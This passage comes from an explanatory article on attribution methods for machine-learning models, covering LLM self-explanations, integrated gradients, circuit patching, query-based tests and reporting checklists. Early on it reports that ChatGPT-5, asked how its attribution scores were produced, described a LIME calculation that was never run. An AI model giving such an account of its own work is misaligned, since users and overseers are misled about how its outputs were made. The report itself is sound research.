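| Area under the curve, single words (lower is better) | 0.13–0.31 | Below 0.1 |
| Suggested changes to fields that flipped the answer | 63–81% | 82–100% |

The comparison gives the established methods an advantage, because they query the model on altered records and the tests do the same. One of them, Certa, keeps changing a record until the answer flips, so all its suggested changes unsurprisingly worked. But the advantage also carries a practical lesson, which is that running the model on altered inputs is a better way to find out how it behaves than asking it. The other attribution method in the study, Lemon, is a variant of LIME. The study did not include SHAP or integrated gradients.

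The self-explanations also changed with the wording of the request. For Claude and Llama, the correlation between the rankings from two different prompts was often between 0 and 0.5. When the researchers asked how the scores were produced, ChatGPT-5's answers mostly described a LIME calculation that had not been run, and some described the numbers as "illustrative placeholders". Claude's answers described a rule of thumb, with a note that it was not the full LIME procedure. *Mind the Gap*, which tested models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on three classification tasks, also found that self-explanations largely matched human judgement but did not fully follow the model's decision process.

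Teofili and colleagues say the established methods require too much computation to be practical for language models. Their hybrid method, Ellmer, asks the model to explain its own output several times, picks the features that appear most often in those explanations, and tests only those features by querying the model. It was about as accurate as the established methods and used as little as a tenth of the computation.

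Even the established methods gave results that depended on the size of the features. For Certa, the correlation between ranking whole fields directly and ranking them by the average score of their words was only 0.15 for ChatGPT-5 and 0.35 for Claude. A user who wants to know which document or field mattered should therefore score documents or fields directly rather than add up word scores.

### Integrated gradients on text

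Integrated gradients avoid most of these queries by using slopes, which can't be calculated for words directly because words don't vary continuously. But a language model first turns each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers called an embedding, and slopes can be calculated for those. Integrated gradients follow the line from a baseline embedding to the real one and give each number in the embedding an attribution. The word's attribution is the sum of these.

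Sundararajan, Taly and Yan suggested an all-zero embedding as the baseline for text. It is easy to compute, but it usually doesn't correspond to any word, and neither do most points on the line between it and the prompt's embeddings. The attributions then compare the prompt with a string of zeros, a comparison few people would choose. Other options are the embeddings of the padding, mask or unknown-word tokens, and each baseline can give different attributions.

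If the baseline is an ordinary word such as "the", every "the" in the prompt gets an attribution of zero even if it affects the output, as black pixels do with a black baseline. If the user has a specific alternative in mind, such as "blue" for "red" in the earlier question about a red car, that word makes more sense as the baseline, but then the user can just run the model on both prompts.

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) reduces the computation in a different way, by using attention weights, the numbers inside a language model that control how much it draws on each earlier word. A model has many attention heads, each with its own weights, and averaging the weights across heads gives poor attributions for some models. The paper's method, AT2, instead learns how much to rely on each head by predicting the effects of removing random parts of the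 prompt. Training takes about 64,000 runs of the model, but each new attribution then takes less than half the time of one run. AT2 did about as well as fitting a new linear model to many removals for each prompt. It also worked for tracing a reasoning model's final answer to parts of its intermediate reasoning.

### Scoring the parts inside a model

The same methods can score a model's internal parts. Researchers look for circuits, small sets of internal connections that carry out a particular task. To test one connection, they replace its activation (the signal it carries) with the activation from a baseline prompt and see whether the model's behaviour changes. A large model has too many connections to test each one this way.

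Edge attribution patching estimates the effect of patching each edge from two forward runs, one on each prompt, and one backward run. It multiplies each change in activation by the slope of the output. Like the plain gradient, this fails where the slope is near zero. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) therefore introduced EAP-IG, which also uses the slopes at points between the two activations, as integrated gradients do. The baseline problem is smaller here than with words, because the model really produces both activations and the researcher chooses the second prompt to differ in the respect under study.

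Researchers use the scores only to propose a circuit. They then check it by switching off the connections outside it and seeing whether the model still performs the task. Circuits found with EAP-IG did better on this test than those found with the simpler method. The paper also shows that a circuit can overlap heavily with a known one and still fail, because a few missing connections can be essential. Many earlier studies had used this overlap to check new circuits instead.

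Butler and colleagues did something similar with the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B. They switched off random sets of heads, fitted boosted trees to the results and used the interactions to decide which heads the model could do without on a question-answering test. This let them remove more heads than a linear fit did. Two heads that do the same job are another case of "or", because each looks unnecessary while the other is working. A researcher has to switch off both to see that the model needs one of them.

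## Checking a conclusion by querying the model, and what to report

Switching off attention heads tests a conclusion directly, because the researcher changes something and runs the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the same approach for input features. To find out whether a feature affects the output within some range, a researcher can try values in that range and look at the outputs.

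### How many queries one feature needs

Bilodeau and colleagues' Theorem 5.1 covers models whose output changes by at most L for each unit of change in the feature. It concerns the earlier test for spurious features, with ε as the smallest difference from the output at x that counts. The user tries m random values from a range of total width w and rejects the null hypothesis if any output differs from the one at x. The theorem gives

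specificity = 1 and sensitivity ≥ 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lw))ᵐ

The specificity is 1 because no query can show a difference if there is none. For the sensitivity, suppose the output differs by ε at some value of the feature. The output can't return to its old level within a distance of less than ε/L, so every query inside an interval of width 2ε/L centred on that value also shows a difference.

With L = 1, a range 0.05 wide and an effect of 0.01, the stretch is 0.02 wide, so a random query lands in it with probability 0.4. Five random queries all miss it with probability 0.6⁵, or about 0.08, so the sensitivity is about 92%. Sensitivity and specificity add up to 1.92, whereas the impossibility theorem limits this sum to 1 for attributions.

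The user has to reject the null hypothesis if a query shows any difference from zero, however small. The proof in the paper's appendix uses this rule, but the main text requires an effect larger than ε, which can miss a real effect. If ε is 0.01 and the output differs from zero by exactly 0.01 at one value and by less everywhere else, no query will exceed ε. Where rounding makes tiny differences meaningless, the user can set a threshold between zero and ε. With a threshold of 0.005, the stretch of values where a query succeeds is half as wide, and each query succeeds with probability 0.2.

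The formula also overestimates sensitivity to effects at the edge of the range. If the output reaches a difference of 0.01 only at the upper end, half of the stretch lies outside the range. The probability per query is again 0.2, so five queries give a sensitivity of 67%, and exceeding 90% takes eleven.

For a single feature, choosing the query values systematically is better than choosing them at random. In this example, the range extends 0.025 to either side of x, and the output can't differ by 0.01 until the feature has moved by at least 0.01. If we query the model at 0.017 above and 0.017 below x, every value where the effect could be is within 0.008 of one of the queries. The output changes by at most 0.008 over that distance, so at one of the two queries it must differ from the output at x by at least 0.002, even if the effect is at the edge of the range.

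Even when L is known, attributions can fail to distinguish functions that behave differently near the input. The functions min(t, 1/2) and max(0, t − 1/2) both have L = 1 and rise from 0 at the baseline t = 0 to 1/2 at t = 1, so each gives an attribution of 1/2. Near t = 1, the first is flat and the second is rising, so a query at t = 1.017 returns 0.5 for the first and 0.517 for the second.

Queries can also settle questions about recourse. Suppose the savings curve is 3t − 2t² and an applicant at t = 1 can move by up to 0.1 either way. An adviser knows that L is at most 2. The outputs at 0.925 and 0.975 average 1.044, and those at 1.025 and 1.075 average 0.944. Each query represents a piece of the range 0.05 wide, and the average output over that piece can differ from the queried output by at most 0.025. These errors can change the difference between the two averages by at most 0.05. Since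 the difference is 0.1, the four queries prove that saving less gives the better score on average.

### Changing several features together

Testing whether any joint change to ten features affects the output takes far more queries. If L limits the change in output per unit of the largest change in any one feature, a random query has to land in the right stretch for all ten features at once, which has a probability of 0.4¹⁰, or about one in 10,000. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a sensitivity of over 90% takes about 20,000 queries, but their formula gives 88% for 20,000 and reaches 90% at about 22,000. If the effect is in a corner of the range, the probability per query is 0.2¹⁰, and reaching 90% takes about 22 million random queries. A regular grid with three values per feature does better, because its 3¹⁰ = 59,049 points are enough to detect the effect wherever it is in the range.

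Bilodeau and colleagues also proved that exponential growth in the number of queries is nearly unavoidable as features are added. Two stretches of width 0.02 fit side by side in a range of 0.05, so ten features give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 separate boxes. A model could be constant except for a small bump in one box, and a query in any other box shows only that the bump isn't there. A test with no false positives therefore needs at least 922 queries to find the bump 90% of the time. Twenty features give more than a million boxes.

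Few users need to test all joint changes. Changing ten features one at a time takes 20 queries, two per feature. Testing every pair as well takes four more queries for each of the 45 pairs, or 200 in total. This detects any effect of at least 0.01 from changing one or two features, but can miss an effect that requires changing three.

For yes-or-no features, L is unnecessary, since there is only one other value to try. One query shows whether flipping a feature changes the output for this input. Checking whether flipping it ever changes the output is much harder, because with 20 such features, the other 19 have 2¹⁹ = 524,288 combinations. *Learning Model Agnostic Explanations via Constraint Programming* (2024) makes a similar point about explanations that name a small set of decisive features, which take exponentially many queries to check exactly on a black box. Sampling supports a weaker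 conclusion. If flipping the feature never changes the output in 300 random combinations, the user can be 95% confident that it does so in fewer than 1% of all combinations.

### What the user still has to know

The calculation requires a value for L. This is easy to find for logistic regression, because a one-unit change in a feature changes the predicted probability by at most a quarter of the feature's weight. For neural networks, it is generally hard. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) notes that even approximating L within any constant factor is NP-hard for three-layer ReLU networks. The user only needs L near the input, but *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) describes the exact local value as intractable too.

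Researchers therefore use upper bounds or estimates. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) estimates L for a given region layer by layer, which requires access to the network's weights. A bound that is too high only wastes queries. If the user assumes L = 10 and the truth is 1, the formula gives 63 random queries when five would be enough. A value that is too low is worse, because the user is more likely to miss the effect. If the user assumes L = 1 and the truth is 5, five queries find the effect 34% of the time, not 92%. Estimates from randomly sampled slopes can be too low because the samples, like random queries, can miss a narrow spike.

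A model whose output jumps, such as a decision tree or any model that returns only "approve" or "reject", has no finite L. For a tree, the user can look up the values at which it splits on the feature and run one query between each neighbouring pair.

The user also has to decide which changes are realistic. For example, a query that changes an applicant's income should also recalculate any feature computed from it. Sarpong and Commey describe using a second model to generate realistic changes, but somebody has to validate that model. They also warn against reading attributions as facts about the world, and the same caution applies to queries. A query can show that a hospital's model predicts more infections when the record mentions antibiotics, but not that antibiotics cause infections, since doctors may give them to sicker patients.

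Outsiders often can't choose their own queries. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies auditors who see only the decisions and explanations for a random sample of people. Each explanation gives a region around the person and a simple rule that is supposed to match the model there. To check the rule, the auditor needs other people from the same region. If the region covers a fifth of the population on each of ten independent features, only about one person in ten million falls into it. Even a large group of applicants who pool their explanations will probably have nobody to compare. An auditor who can query the model can run it on inputs inside the region instead.

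This result does not cover Shapley values because, as Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg point out, it is unclear what region or rule they correspond to. This is not an advantage, because an auditor can't test a claim about the model's behaviour until someone states where it is supposed to hold.

### Searching with attributions, confirming with queries

Attributions can help you choose what to query first. Suppose a network reads an X-ray as 1,000 patches, and its score is 1 if the picture contains a hospital tag or a scanner's serial number and 0 if it contains neither. One X-ray has both marks, in separate patches. Blanking the patches one at a time takes 1,000 queries and never changes the score, because at least one mark always remains. The gradient is zero for the same reason. Blanking every pair would take 499,500 queries.

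Integrated gradients do better here. If the score follows the earlier "or" formula x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ as the marks fade in from a blank picture, 50 steps give each mark an attribution of 0.49 and every other patch 0. In a real network the other patches would have some attribution too, so a careful user might blank each of the ten patches with the highest attributions (10 queries) and each pair of them (45 queries). Blanking both marks lowers the score from 1 to 0. The search takes 50 gradient computations and 55 ordinary runs.

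The attributions alone could not have established this, because the "and" model and the average also give each mark 1/2. The queries distinguish the three, but only for one X-ray. The user would have to repeat the last few queries on other pictures before drawing conclusions about the network in general. Even if none of the 55 queries had changed the score, the network could still have depended on a feature they did not test, because a feature whose effects cancel may never reach the top ten.

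Blanking a random half of the patches can also narrow a search, without attributions. Each query removes both marks a quarter of the time, so ten queries would probably reveal that the score depends on something, and further halving would locate it. This works well in the example, where nothing else affects the score, but with a real network, blanking half of an X-ray may change the score for many other reasons.

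In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) built the two steps into a tool for image models, using attributions to internal components instead of input features. In one case, a model misclassified a picture of a melanoma because someone had written the word "regular" across it. The component with the highest attribution responded to text. When the user switched that component off and ran the model again, the model classified the picture correctly.

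Eight machine-learning researchers and engineers tried the tool on two other faults, and all eight corrected both. Some did so without identifying the fault or the component responsible, so a successful correction doesn't prove that the user's explanation was right. The participants also warned that a fix for one picture may not work on others.

Checking one attribution method against another does not replace querying the model. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP, integrated gradients and simpler scores for a model's internal features with the measured effects of changing those features directly. Agreement among the methods did not predict their agreement with the measured effects. When the researchers inserted sentiment, the scores located it well above chance, but they failed to locate deletions.

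Some applied studies check their explanations, but leniently. *Multimodal Machine Learning for Early Prediction of Metastasis* (2026) masked the features of its cancer models from the highest SHAP value to the lowest, then in reverse order, and recorded the outputs. The paper concludes that all the models' explanations are at least moderately faithful. For breast cancer, however, the two output curves were extremely close, so the SHAP ranking did little better than its reverse.

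### What to publish with an attribution

Readers can only judge an attribution if they know how someone produced it. Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items for studies that report attributions:

1. the model and the exact output explained, such as a probability or the score behind it
2. what counts as a feature, and any rescaling or smoothing before display
3. the baseline
4. the value function, or the distribution of altered inputs
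5. the path, or the way the program samples sets of features
6. the axioms the method satisfies
7. the number of samples or steps, the random seeds and the remaining error
8. the result of a sanity check, such as randomising the network's weights
9. a measure of how faithful or stable the attributions are
10. known ways in which the method fails in this setting

Items 3 to 5 determine which quantity the numbers estimate, and a reader can't reproduce the exact values without them. Item 6 adds little, since the axioms follow from the method.

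A single figure is not enough for item 7. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) argues against publishing one run as the explanation, because repeated runs often rank the top features differently even when the values look stable. The choice of background rows also affects which features rank highest. *Lightweight structure-aware explanations for rule-based models* drew different random backgrounds of 30 cases each for a model of radiotherapy risk, and two top-ten lists shared only about six features on average.

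Sarpong and Commey overlook this in their example of a completed checklist. The example describes exact SHAP values for a credit model with 1,000 reference rows from the training data and reports no sampling error. The calculation is exact for those 1,000 rows, but another 1,000 would give somewhat different values.

A larger gap is that no item asks what the attribution is supposed to establish. The first three come under the heading of specifying the question, but they cover only the output, the features and the baseline. The claim about the model belongs there too, with the range of changes, the smallest effect that counts and the result of any queries. For the X-ray, a full report could be this short:

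| Item | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Question | Does the score depend on marks that have nothing to do with the patient? |
| Change and effect that count | Blanking one or two patches, with a change in score of at least 0.1 |
| Output and features | The network's score for one X-ray, divided into 1,000 patches |
| Baseline and path | A blank picture, straight line |
| Estimator and sample size | Integrated gradients, 50 steps; attributions add up to 0.98 against a change in score of 1 |
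| Queries | 55, on the ten highest patches and their pairs; only blanking both marks changed the score, from 1 to 0 |
| Not tested | Other X-rays, and patches outside the top ten |

For SHAP, the baseline and path entry would list the value function and the background rows, and the next entry would list the number of sampled sets and the variation between runs.

Published work often falls short of this. *Explainable Machine Learning Predictive Models for Surgical Site Infections* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 77 studies with 98 models and found that incomplete reporting of feature definitions and of the reasons for the explanations limited their clinical use. The review also counts how often each kind of feature appears in the models' top tens, combining rankings based on regression coefficients, SHAP values and other scores. The count shows what researchers have reported as important,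 but the scores measure different things, so a feature that appears often may not have the same effect in each model.

When two published attributions disagree, Sarpong and Commey suggest checking first that they explain the same output with the same features, then comparing their value functions and baselines, and then estimating the sampling error of each. The methods really disagree only if all of these match. A reader with access to the model can also test the change in question by running the model on it.
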